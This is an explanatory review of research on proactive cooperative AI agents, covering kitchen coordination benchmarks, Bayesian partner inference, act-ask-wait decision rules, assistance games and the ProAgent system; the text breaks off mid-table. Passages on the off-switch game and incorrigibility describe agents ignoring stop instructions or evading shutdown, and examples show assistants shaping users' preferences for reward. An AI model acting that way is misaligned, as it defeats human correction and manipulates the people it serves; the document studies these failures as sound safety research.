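# Proactive cooperative AI agents: how language models anticipate what teammates need, and what happens when they guess wrong

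## What it means for an agent to help before being asked

A proactive agent anticipates a need and acts to meet it without a request. For example, two cooks are making a soup that takes three onions, and two are already in the pot. While one cook carries over the third, the other fetches a plate without being asked, so that they can serve the soup as soon as it is ready. For some years, researchers have tried to build programs that can do what the second cook does, recently using large language models, the text-trained networks behind chatbots.

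Helping before being asked can backfire when an agent wrongly predicts what its teammate will do. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes a kitchen where one soup is ready and another pot still needs an onion. Given the floor plan, the person should add the onion while the program serves the soup. But the person is standing near the plates and seems about to pick one up. A program that expects its partner to act optimally also goes for a plate, so neither of them brings the onion.

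In that case, the program misjudged its teammate's intention. An intention is what a teammate is trying to do next, or to achieve overall, as an observer infers it from behaviour, words or context. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals and beliefs to others and use these to predict their behaviour. The term comes from a 1978 paper by the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff. A skill is a multi-step action, such as "fetch a plate", that a planner selects and a controller carries out move by move.

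Researchers define proactivity in slightly different ways. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, define it as anticipatory behaviour that addresses a user's needs, opportunities or problems without an explicit request. The survey *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) defines it relative to an instruction, which may be a current request or an automation rule that someone set up earlier. By that definition, a calendar alert that goes off at its preset time is not proactive, even though the machine starts the interaction. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) separates anticipating needs from pursuing goals autonomously. A coding agent that works through a bug report for an hour largely chooses its own methods, but it is carrying out a request rather than anticipating a need.

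### The teammate and the assistant

The two cooks are peers in a common-payoff game, in which all players have the same goal and receive the same reward. Both know what counts as success, and neither needs the other's permission to use a pot.

In an example from Oh and colleagues, a researcher is busy at nine in the evening with the main experiments for a paper. An AI assistant detects that the paper still lacks an executive summary and some ablations (runs that remove one component of a system to show what it contributed). It waits until the researcher has gone to bed and the processor is free, then runs the ablations, checks them and drafts the summary. It adds the results to the appendix without asking but leaves the summary for the researcher to review.

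That last difference is in intervention depth, or how far an agent goes without being asked. Oh and colleagues distinguish between preparing material without showing it, suggesting something for review, and acting without further confirmation. The permitted depth varies by task as well as by person. A developer may let an agent edit test code freely but insist on reviewing every change to the application itself. After a few bad edits, the developer may start reviewing changes to the test code too.

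A result from the kitchen game need not hold for an assistant, or vice versa. In the kitchen, a guess was good enough if the team delivers more soup. An assistant has no such score, because what the user wants is partly in the user's head, and the user may value an undisturbed evening more than a finished appendix. Mistakes also have different consequences. A misplaced plate wastes a few steps, whereas someone has to read and undo unwanted work, and may be less willing to accept help next time. The kitchen also has no actions that a partner could forbid, so a high score there is not evidence of restraint. Finally, asking before acting is often sensible for an assistant, but the cooks in the standard game have no way to ask a question.

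### What a language-model agent consists of

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. A prompt states the task, the rules and the present situation. A memory holds what happened earlier, tools let the output change something (send a message, run a program), and a controller turns the chosen step into concrete operations. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) describes the same arrangement as memories, internal and external actions, and a repeating decision cycle. For example, the kitchen agent in *ProAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) receives the situation as sentences about who holds an onion and which pot is empty, and a path-search routine controls its movement. Oh and colleagues call the software around the model the harness, and include permissions among the things it must manage.

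### The kitchen: Overcooked-AI

The soup kitchen is a real test environment that Carroll and colleagues built in 2019 as a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. They wanted a task where coordination is hard but learning algorithms still work well. Two players move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, tip the soup into a dish and carry it to a serving point. Each delivery earns a shared 20 points. At every step, a player can move in one of four directions, stand still or "interact" with whatever is in front of it. A standard episode lasts 400 steps. Both players see the whole kitchen, so the only thing hidden from each is what the other intends to do.

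Five floor plans, or layouts, have become standard:

- Cramped Room is a single tight space where the players easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each player a different strength, one being better placed to fill pots and the other to deliver.
- Coordination Ring is a loop that both players must travel without blocking each other.
- Counter Circuit rewards a trick that is not obvious, which is to pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them round.
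- Forced Coordination separates the players, so that neither can serve a soup alone.

Results for Forced Coordination deserve separate attention. In the other four layouts, one competent cook can make and deliver soup while the partner does nothing useful, so a team may score respectably despite poor teamwork. In Forced Coordination, the team scores zero if one player fails to hand over what the other needs, but the players cannot collide. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) still evaluates on all five layouts, with the same full view of the kitchen and the same 20 points per soup.

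### Partners that learn by trial and error

Before language models, researchers mostly trained kitchen partners by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays a very large number of games and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. In self-play, the most common form, the program plays every game with a copy of itself.

Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, and it trains agents to cooperate very well with copies of themselves, but these agents can struggle with strangers. Working with a partner never met in training, without prior agreement, is called zero-shot coordination. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever and earn a point if they choose the same one. If nothing distinguishes the levers, they match one time in ten. If one lever is worth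 only 0.9 points, strangers who choose at random among the other nine can expect 1/9 of a point, about 0.11, while strangers who both choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out get 0.9. Self-play does not find this solution, because two copies that train together settle on one of the nine and score a perfect 1.0. They then fail with a copy from another training run that settled on a different lever.

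Hu and colleagues used the term "zero-shot coordination" fairly strictly, for cases where the designers of both agents have prepared them for unfamiliar partners and neither agent learns during play. If an agent may learn during play, the setting is usually called ad hoc teamwork. Later authors use "zero-shot coordination" more loosely. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) requires only that agents cooperate with new partners without additional training, and many papers include people among the partners.

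The lever problem also appears in the kitchen. Carroll and colleagues paired their agents with 60 people recruited online. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot, so they waited for soup from it while the human filled the bottom one. In the Coordination Ring layout, they acted as if everyone would move in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. An agent trained with a rough statistical model of human play did better than the self-play methods in three layouts and about as well as the best of them in the other two.

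In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) propose that the self-play agents broke down with strangers because strangers left the kitchen in states the agents had never seen, for example with a plate on an odd counter. This would explain the failures without assuming that the agents lacked insight into their partners. The researchers trained ten agents in ordinary self-play, and ten more in self-play that began each episode from positions collected when different agents had played together. No agent in either group trained with another. If unfamiliar positions were the problem, the second group should cope better with strangers.

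| Layout | Ordinary self-play: own partner | Ordinary self-play: stranger | Varied starts: own partner | Varied starts: stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

*Average points per episode, from Gessler and colleagues.*

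The second group did cope better, by a wide margin in the three layouts where strangers had caused trouble. In Forced Coordination the loss almost disappears. In Coordination Ring a gap of about 70 points remains, and clashing habits may still explain part of it. Carroll and colleagues had considered the explanation this experiment supports in 2019 and thought it unlikely. Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination and built a successor with hidden information and chance events.

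This matters for language-model agents in particular. An agent that plans from a written description of the rules does not depend on a narrow set of practised positions. If it outscores a self-play agent when both play with unfamiliar partners, we cannot tell from the score whether it understood its partner better or only kept working where the self-play agent froze, for example when a plate was in the wrong place.

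The standard remedy for reinforcement learners is to train them with a wider range of partners. Because a shared reward pushes agents that learn together towards the same way of playing, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 self-play agents separately. They kept an untrained, a half-trained and an expert version of each. A new agent then learned to play with all these versions, which stayed fixed so that it had to adapt to them. They call the method Fictitious Co-Play. Teams of the new agent and a simulated human made 10.6 deliveries per episode, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with experts. In a study with 114 people, it outscored agents trained by older methods, and people preferred it as a partner. The large benefit from including less skilled partners fits the unfamiliar-positions account rather well, though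 the experiment was not designed to test it.

Training with partners of varied skill does not prepare an agent for partners with different goals. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) uses a version of the kitchen that also has tomatoes, and considers a person who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. A Fictitious Co-Play agent ignores this preference and adds onions, which spoils the person's tomato soup and produces mixed orders worth nothing. Every partner in its training pool had been pursuing the shared reward. When a partner has a private preference, the peer setting has the same central difficulty as the assistant setting, and more practice at the shared score does not help.

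### From the railway clerk to the language model

In *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (1980), Perrault and Allen treated helping as inferring another agent's goal, adopting it and trying to achieve it. In one example, a customer asks a shop clerk where the steaks are, and the clerk replies "How many do you want?" The clerk has inferred that the customer wants steaks and has decided to fetch them, though the customer may only have wanted directions. Perrault and Allen's program simulated an information clerk at a railway station. It applied rules of the form "if someone wants to do an action, they plausibly want its effects". Several rules could apply at once and none was certain, so the program ranked the results by plausibility. This approach, called plan recognition, suited the railway station because travellers there want only a few kinds of thing.

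Mixed-initiative interfaces, in which the user and the software can each take the lead, introduced probability into the decision of when to help. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that examined incoming email and estimated how likely the reader was to want the calendar. It learned to do this from about a thousand messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Based on that probability and the benefits and drawbacks of acting, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment. When it could not confidently identify a meeting's day and time, it opened the calendar to a suitable week and left the rest to the user.

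An agent's options have changed little since then. *Proactive Service Agents* lists silence, asking, assisting and acting. But language models have widened the range of goals an agent can guess. Perrault and Allen wrote inference rules by hand for one narrow domain, and Horvitz trained a classifier for one task. A language model can propose a plausible goal for a cook, a programmer or a traveller without separate training for each, and the same agent may have the tools to act on its guess.

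### Four questions

Horvitz also listed the problems with 1990s software agents: poor guesses about users' goals, too little weight on the benefits and drawbacks of acting, poor timing, and too few chances for the user to steer. These criticisms still apply and lead to four questions to ask about any experiment on proactive help.

Help given before it is requested can be judged on four criteria. The first is whether the agent read the intention correctly, as the second cook had to do in seeing that the onion was on its way to the pot. The second is whether the agent acted on that reading, since a program can predict where the onion is going and still fetch another one that the pot has no room for. The third is timing. A cook who picks up the plate much too early has no free hand for anything else, and an assistant that runs ablations at nine in the evening takes the processor from more important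 experiments. The fourth is whether the agent had the authority to go that far. The cook always does, while the researcher's assistant could add to the appendix but had to leave the summary for review. A count of soups delivered doesn't separate the first three criteria, and it doesn't measure authority.

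## Theory: when acting on a guess pays

The cook who fetches a plate unasked has to work out what the other cook is doing, then decide whether the guess is good enough to act on. Both steps have a fairly simple mathematical form, which is useful mainly for showing which numbers the decision depends on.

### Inferring a skill from a few steps

Inverse planning means inferring a goal by finding which goal would make the observed actions most likely. A planner works from a goal to actions, and an observer uses Bayes' rule to work from actions back to a goal. For each skill the partner might be using, the observer multiplies the skill's earlier probability by the probability that someone using that skill would take the step just seen. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

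Suppose the partner is fetching either a plate or an onion, and the observer starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. A cook fetching a plate steps towards the plates with probability 0.8, and a cook fetching an onion does so with probability 0.2. The partner takes one step towards the plates. Multiplying each starting probability by the probability of that step gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for "fetch plate" and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for "fetch onion", so the probability of "fetch plate" rises to 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. A second step in the same direction raises it to 0.94. If the third step goes the other way, it drops back to 0.80. Each step towards the plates multiplies the odds of "fetch plate" by four, and each step the other way divides them by four.

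Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, run this calculation alongside a language model in kitchen games. The language model chooses the agent's own skills, while ordinary code tracks the probability of each skill the partner might be using. The starting probabilities come from a tally of the skills the partner seems to have completed, with one added to each count so that no skill starts at zero. If the two skills above were the only ones and the partner had fetched three plates and one onion, the probability of "fetch plate" would start at 4/6, or 0.67, and a single step towards the plates would raise it to 0.89.

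The agent cannot look up how a stranger moves when fetching a plate, so Goel and colleagues substitute its own controller: the partner probably moves as the agent would in its place. They also assume that the partner keeps to one skill within each short window of observation. With these shortcuts, the agent identified the skill of unfamiliar partners correctly 79% of the time in an open kitchen and 61% in Forced Coordination. (They also use surprising steps to trigger replanning, which concerns what the agent does with its estimate.)

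This arithmetic can produce confidence without good evidence in two ways. First, the agent can use the wrong likelihoods. If the plates lie on the way to the onions, a step towards the plates is equally likely under both skills, so the probability should stay at 0.5. An agent that kept using 0.8 and 0.2 would be 98% sure of "fetch plate" after three such steps. Second, the list of skills can be incomplete. Goel and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, which they name as a limitation. The probabilities of the listed skills always add up to one, so if the partner is going to wash a dish and that skill isn't listed, the agent will still divide all its confidence between plates and onions, perhaps very unevenly.

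### Act, ask or wait

Let p be the probability that the guess is right. Acting on a correct guess gains g, acting on a wrong one costs c, and asking first costs k, mostly in the other person's attention. Waiting counts as zero. Assume for now that an answer settles the matter, meaning that the person knows what they want and replies truthfully and at once. The expected values are then:

- acting: pg − (1 − p)c
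- asking: pg − k
- waiting: 0

An agent that asks first gains g if its guess was right and avoids the loss c if it was wrong, but it loses k by asking in either case. Acting without asking beats waiting when p, the probability that the guess is right, is greater than c/(g + c). Asking beats acting when the expected loss from a mistake, (1 − p)c, is greater than k. Asking beats waiting when the expected gain, pg, is greater than k.

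Take g = 10 and k = 1, and compare a mistake that costs 40 with one that costs 2.

| Probability that the guess is right | Mistake costs 40 | Mistake costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | wait | wait |
| 0.10 to 0.50 | ask | ask |
| 0.50 to 0.975 | ask | act |
| Above 0.975 | act | act |

After watching its teammate take two steps towards the plates, an agent has a 0.94 probability of guessing correctly. It should act if the penalty for a mistake is 2. If the penalty is 40, it should ask or watch a third step, which would raise the probability to 0.985. In the standard kitchen game, the agent can't ask, so with a penalty of 40 it should act rather than wait once the probability exceeds 40/50, or 0.8. Even when the agent can ask, it does at least as well by acting if a question and a mistake each carry a penalty of 2.

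Horvitz derived the same rule in 1999 from four utilities, one for each combination of acting or not acting and the user having or not having the goal. The gain g is how much acting raises utility when the user has the goal, and c is how much it lowers utility when the user doesn't. If the agent can also ask the user, the single threshold becomes two, one between doing nothing and asking, and one between asking and acting. His main addition is that the thresholds change with circumstances. The threshold for acting rises when the user is deep in another task, because a calendar that pops up unwanted is worse then. It falls on a larger screen, where the calendar covers less of what the user is looking at, and when the user is in a hurry, because going without help does more harm. Users of his email program, LookOut, could enter their own utilities or just set the two thresholds.

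Horvitz treated timing separately. He recorded how long people looked at a message before opening the calendar themselves, and found that they spent longer on longer messages, up to a point. LookOut used this to delay its offers, because someone who will probably want the calendar may not want it before they finish reading.

The value of asking depends heavily on how accurate the person's answers are. Suppose the guess is equally likely to be right or wrong, acting on a right guess gains 10, acting on a wrong one loses 40, and asking loses 1. If the person always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If one answer in ten is wrong, the agent sometimes misses the gain and sometimes makes a mistake that the person approved, and the value falls to 1.5. If fewer than 84% of answers are correct, waiting is better than asking. Accuracy could fall that low when, for example, an agent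 requests approval for a long list of file changes that nobody will read.

Valuing waiting at zero is also too simple, because an agent may learn something while it waits. Suppose an agent has a 0.5 chance of being right, can't ask, and a mistake is worth −40. Acting now has an expected value of −15. If the agent watches its teammate take two more steps and acts only if both are towards the plates, its expected value is 2.4, before subtracting anything for the delay. Watching is a little like asking a question without interrupting the teammate, but the answer is less reliable and takes longer.

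The rule also leaves out the options of preparing work without showing it and deferring the work. Reducing g can account for the time someone spends reviewing correct work. Loss of trust is harder to include because the harm extends to every later offer. Oh and colleagues found that a single overstep can cause this loss even when the result was correct.

### Why half the offers can be wrong

An assistant faces this decision all day, and at most moments nobody needs help, so even a fairly accurate detector can lead it to make more unneeded offers than needed ones. Suppose help is needed at 10% of moments, and a detector catches 80% of those needs but also fires at 10% of the other moments. Of 1,000 moments, 100 involve a need, and the detector catches 80 of them. It also fires at 90 of the 900 moments when nobody needs help. The assistant therefore makes 170 offers, of which 80 (47%) are right.

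When the detector fires and the agent knows nothing else, the value of p to use in the rule is 47%. That is high enough to justify asking a question in both columns of the table, but too low to justify unrequested action in either. Reducing false alarms would improve the detector's accuracy much more than catching more needs would. A detector that caught every need would still be right in only 53% of its offers, but one that fired wrongly at 2% of the moments when no help was needed, instead of 10%, would be right in about 82%. To reach the 97.5% needed for acting when a mistake costs 40, it could fire wrongly at only about 0.2% of those moments.

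The problem gets worse as the agent checks more often. If it checks after every keystroke instead of after every finished paragraph, the share of checks at which a teammate needs help may fall to 1%. Then 7% of the same detector's offers would be right.

A test set can hide this, and so can a training set like Horvitz's, where half the messages concerned scheduling. If only one message in ten concerns scheduling in a user's real inbox, a program that assumes an even split will be far too confident. A message whose wording is four times as common in scheduling mail as in other mail has a 0.80 probability of concerning scheduling under the even split, but 0.31 in the real inbox. LookOut kept learning from each user's own mail, which could correct the error over time. Anyone reading a benchmark score for proactive help should check how often the benchmark's cases call for no help.

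### Assistance games: uncertainty as a reason to ask

So far, the agent's interest in getting things right has come from the numbers we gave it. Assistance games are an attempt to explain where that interest should come from. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, both players' actions, and a goal that only the human knows. Both players know the initial probability of each possible goal and can see each other's actions.

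The earlier method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, if the person wants coffee in the morning, a robot that adopted the inferred reward as its own would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, it would try to get coffee for the person. Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, but someone who wants a robot to learn might explain things or show it where the spare coffee is kept. The shared reward in an assistance game gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without a separate reward for either.

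Their example with office supplies shows how large the effect can be. A human makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, but the robot would then conclude that the human wants staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the first two items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

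So people who know that an agent is learning from them have good reason to behave differently from people working alone. In simulations with 500 randomly chosen goals, demonstrations designed to teach left the robot with a better estimate of the goal than demonstrations by an expert who ignored it. The robot did best when it assumed the human's behaviour was somewhere between random and perfect. It learned nothing when it assumed random behaviour, and it also did badly when it assumed perfect behaviour, because many different goals lead to the same perfect route and the human could not show which one was right.

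The same reasoning supports accepting correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can carry out an action directly, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. These options correspond to acting, waiting and asking, with no penalty for asking. Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1. Acting directly has an expected value of 5. A human who knows the true value will allow the action when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad, so proposing the action has an expected value of 9, which is 4 more than acting directly.

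Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better when the robot is unsure whether an action is good or bad, because the person's decision carries information the robot lacks. This advantage shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain.

The result weakens when people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. In their model, people err mostly when little is at stake. A harsher assumption is that the person judges correctly with a fixed probability. In that case, with the numbers above, a robot that is 90% sure still does better by deferring if the person is right more than 69% of the time, but a robot that is 99% sure does better only if the person is right more than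 96% of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the human has limited rationality, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

An agent that is too sure of its guess will make more mistakes and also give less weight to a person who objects. But the survey *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites work from 2017 which found that too much uncertainty about the reward also makes an agent perform poorly. When asking questions has a downside, such an agent could ask too many.

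For years, researchers could solve assistance games only with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the building game *Minecraft* with more than 10^400 possible goals. Only the human sees the plan of the house. Placing or removing a block correctly earns one point, and doing so incorrectly loses one.

With those rewards, acting is better than waiting only if the assistant is more than 50% sure of a block. A standard reinforcement-learning method started with mostly wrong guesses and learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues got better results by training a network to predict the goal and the human's next actions, then using those predictions to search through possible futures. A simulated human working alone took 200 building actions and completed 71% of the house. With the new assistant's help, the simulated human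 took 158 actions, and together they completed 80%.

Real players also needed fewer actions with this assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one block, it removed the rest of the extra layer. As the theory predicts, the assistant treated the correction as evidence about the goal. The houses used for testing were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as those in training, so its training was a good guide to what players might want. It also needed an accurate model of human behaviour, which Laidlaw and colleagues regard as essential.

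*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a human and an assistant who both learn over repeated encounters, rather than in a single fixed game. It measures how far they fall short of a set fraction of what the best pair of strategies would have earned in hindsight, and gives efficient algorithms for both players. This is progress on a problem that has often been too hard to compute, but real users do not follow the algorithm designed for the human player.

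### When the right goal is missing

Everything above assumes that the true goal is among those the agent considers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what happens when it isn't. (CIRL is the abbreviation of the original name for assistance games.) An agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50. The human knows the risky action's value and can tell the agent. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the agent calculates the risky action's value as 2 or 54.

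An agent with the error still listens to the human and updates its probabilities correctly, but this makes no difference because the risky action looks better to it whichever case it believes it is in. The two cases are equally likely, so the −50 comes up in 5% of games. That is an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the 2 that anyone can gain in the best outcome. Telling the agent to stop doesn't help either, because it treats the instruction only as more evidence about which case it is in.

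Carey then makes the stop instruction binding, so the agent must obey it whatever it has calculated. The human can now earn 0.9 on average by asking for the safe action and stopping the agent if it does something else. The losses return if the agent can find a route on which nobody can stop it. He concludes that a safeguard should depend on one small component that engineers can check, rather than on the whole model of what people want being right. This seems right, and it applies to modest assistants too. The kitchen agent kept adding onions to a tomato soup because it had no hypothesis under which its partner wanted tomatoes.

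*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that when an agent can be switched off and can also tamper with its own reward, no single reward added up over time can satisfy all five standard criteria for accepting correction. It proposes keeping separate rewards in a strict order of priority, so that the agent considers the task only when choosing among actions that the safety rewards allow.

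An agent with a complete list of possible goals may still guess wrong. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, shape A needs the next block at the side, while shape B can take it at the side or on top. The human wants A and puts the block at the side. Someone building A would always do that, and someone building B would do it half the time, so the move only doubles the odds on A. If the robot began with a probability of 0.30 for A, it is now at 0.46, and it goes on to build B. Putting the block on top would have made the robot certain of B, so whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B, the human has no move that prevents the wrong shape.

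Here it helps for the robot to treat the move as a signal, but not to assume that the human is more rational. A person who wanted B and knew that the robot was watching would have put the block on top, which would have been unambiguous, so a block at the side indicates that the person wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in one class of games, where each goal can be matched with a different action, treating moves as signals lets the human steer the robot to any goal from any starting belief. They check the result on the block-building example.

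But people often aren't signalling. A person who wants B may put the block at the side without thinking about it, and the robot may then build A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that reads actions as signals is at least easier to steer, whether or not the person intended a signal. This argument is reasonable for a person who knows how the robot interprets actions, but less convincing for someone who has just installed an assistant.

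### Guesses that the agent makes come true

An agent's help also changes the situation in which it observes the person. For example, a kitchen agent might guess that its partner will fetch an onion, and so take the only clean plate. The partner, who was about to take the plate, finds it gone and fetches an onion instead. If the agent tallies completed skills, as described above, it adds one to the count for onions. After eight such rounds, it gives "fetch onion" a starting probability of 0.9, although the plate was never available to the partner.

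The agent's predictions in this example are accurate. The partner fetches an onion every time, so a test that only compares predictions with behaviour would find nothing wrong. An agent that applied Bayes' rule carefully would avoid the mistake about preferences. Once the plate is gone, the partner will fetch an onion whichever job they would have preferred, so the observation should not change the agent's estimate of that preference. The agent can also occasionally leave the plate in place and see what the partner does. Similarly, an assistant that drafts a reply to every email will see its user send many of the drafts but learn little about what the user would have written.

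Help can also change what people want. The goal in an assistance game is fixed from the start, so the theory does not cover a person whose wishes change because of the assistant. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extend the usual mathematics so that an action can change both the world and the standard by which the person judges it.

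One of their examples concerns Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant was rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging her. It therefore supports her old habits, and she ends up truly satisfied. The Alice who made the request might have been horrified, even though her later satisfaction seems to confirm the assistant's reading of what she wanted.

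In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he dislikes. He would rate the first one at −100, but seeing it would change his preferences so that he would rate the next at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, showing him conspiracy theories is the best policy over any period longer than two steps.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) find that judging everything by the person's original wishes doesn't solve the problem either. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him indefinitely. A therapy chatbot built this way might encourage a user's unhealthy patterns of thought long after he would have begun to question them. Planning over a shorter period removes some incentives to influence people but creates others. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining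 what the system should aim for, and each either rewards influence that people may not want or is so cautious that in many situations the best action is to do nothing.

I think that result matters little for small favours such as fetching a plate. It matters more for an assistant that works with the same person for months and learns from which offers they accept. Some researchers try to avoid guessing the goal altogether by training agents for empowerment, which means rewarding them for keeping a person's options open.

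### Numbers that theory cannot supply

All these results take probabilities and losses as given. A language model can output a confidence of 98%, but we have to observe it to learn how often it is right at that confidence. With g = 10, k = 1 and a loss of 40 from a mistake, an agent with 98% confidence should act. If it is right only 85% of the time, acting is worth 2.5 and asking would have been worth 7.5. The formulas also don't show whether an agent that computes the right answer will follow it.

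The downsides are just as uncertain, and they differ from person to person. An agent that overestimates the value of its own help will act on weakly supported guesses, because the threshold c/(g + c) falls as g rises. Experiments with people are needed to measure how much an interruption disrupts them, or how carefully they answer when an assistant asks for the fifth time in an hour.

The formula does not account for authority. If p and g are high enough, the agent should act under the rule even when the decision belongs to someone else. Adding a very large penalty for overstepping would not fix this, because a sufficiently confident agent would still act. It is safer for the agent to check first which actions it is permitted to take and apply the rule only to those. The assistant in the earlier example must leave the summary for review even if it is 99% sure that the researcher will like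 it.

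## ProAgent: predicting a teammate and planning around the prediction

The rule for acting on a guess needs a probability, but ProAgent works without one. Zhang and colleagues released this kitchen agent in 2023 and presented it at AAAI in 2024. At each decision, a language model writes a short analysis of the kitchen, names the skill it expects the teammate to use next, and picks a compatible skill for the agent. Later kitchen agents have kept much of this design, and researchers in 2026 still use ProAgent as a baseline. Its original scores are dated, however, because they come from 2023 language models and the newest agents it was tested against are from the same year.

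### One decision, from text to movement

Before a game starts, the language model receives a fixed text that Zhang and colleagues call the knowledge library. It contains the goal, a list of the skills the agent may use, and an instruction to write an analysis before choosing a skill. It can also contain worked examples, each with a scene, an analysis and a choice. The model needs no training for the kitchen, but someone has to write the library.

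The game stores the kitchen as a grid of symbols, so a small program translates it into sentences. These give the positions of the pots, dispensers and serving point, then what each player is holding and what each pot contains. In one of the paper's examples, the agent plays Alice and its teammate is Bob. The pot is empty and neither player is holding anything.

The agent adds some recent history to this description. Its memory stores earlier descriptions, analyses, predictions and choices, and a setting determines how many go into the prompt. The simplest method retrieves the last few decisions. In another version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues also describe retrieving the past decisions most similar to the present one.

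The model begins its answer with an analysis, writing that the pot is empty and both players have free hands. It then predicts that Bob will pick up a dish and chooses "pick up an onion" for Alice. Writing the analysis first is a common technique called chain of thought. A language model produces its answer piece by piece, so what it has already written about the kitchen can influence its choice.

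The model may choose a skill that Alice cannot perform, such as filling a dish with soup when she has no dish. A component called the Verificator checks each skill's preconditions, the facts that must hold before the skill can start. If one fails, the agent sends the scene and the failed skill back to the model and asks it to work out step by step why the skill is impossible, then make a new plan. The agent can repeat this exchange up to three times, but Zhang and colleagues found that once was usually enough.

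Finally, the controller turns the skill "pick up an onion" into moves. It finds a route to the onions with best-first search, which explores the most promising squares first. If Bob blocks the route, it looks for another. If the model gives no clear goal, the controller moves Alice at random, which sometimes frees her from a standoff with a trained partner that relies on her stepping aside. When the skill is finished, the controller reports back and the next decision begins.

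### Correcting a wrong prediction

In the example, Bob picks up an onion instead of a dish. This is harmless because the soup needs three onions, but ProAgent's memory still contains the prediction about the dish. If the agent left it there, the model would treat it as true at the next decision.

Zhang and colleagues offer two ways to correct a wrong prediction. The agent can replace the prediction in its memory with what Bob actually did, or keep the prediction and add a note that it was wrong. The note lets the model look for the cause of the mistake, such as Bob's habit of fetching onions whenever the pot is empty, but it makes the prompt longer. In the other version of the paper, the agent keeps every past prediction next to the teammate's real behaviour and adds both to the next prompt. A failed skill can also correct a belief, because the agent then requests a new plan, which comes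 with a new prediction.

Unlike Bayes' rule, neither remedy gives the correction a definite weight. The model reads a sentence about its mistake and may change its next prediction a lot, a little or not at all. The correction also comes after the teammate has visibly done something other than what the model predicted, so it can improve the next choice of skill but not the one based on the wrong prediction.

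### The scores, then and now

Zhang and colleagues compared ProAgent with five trained agents: self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and three other methods that train a population of agents. They used the five standard layouts and ran five episodes for each of the 36 ways to assign the six agents to the two roles. An agent's score is its average with all the others, first as Player 0 and then as Player 1. The roles matter because in some layouts the two starting positions come with different jobs.

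Three years later, a different team repeated the comparison while testing its own agent. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran ProAgent and the same five training methods in the same layouts.

| Layout and role | ProAgent, 2023 | Best trained agent, 2023 | ProAgent, 2026 | Best trained agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
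| Cramped Room, Player 0 | 197.3 | 196.3 | 171.0 | 175.8 |
| Cramped Room, Player 1 | 194.2 | 196.0 | 168.3 | 170.3 |
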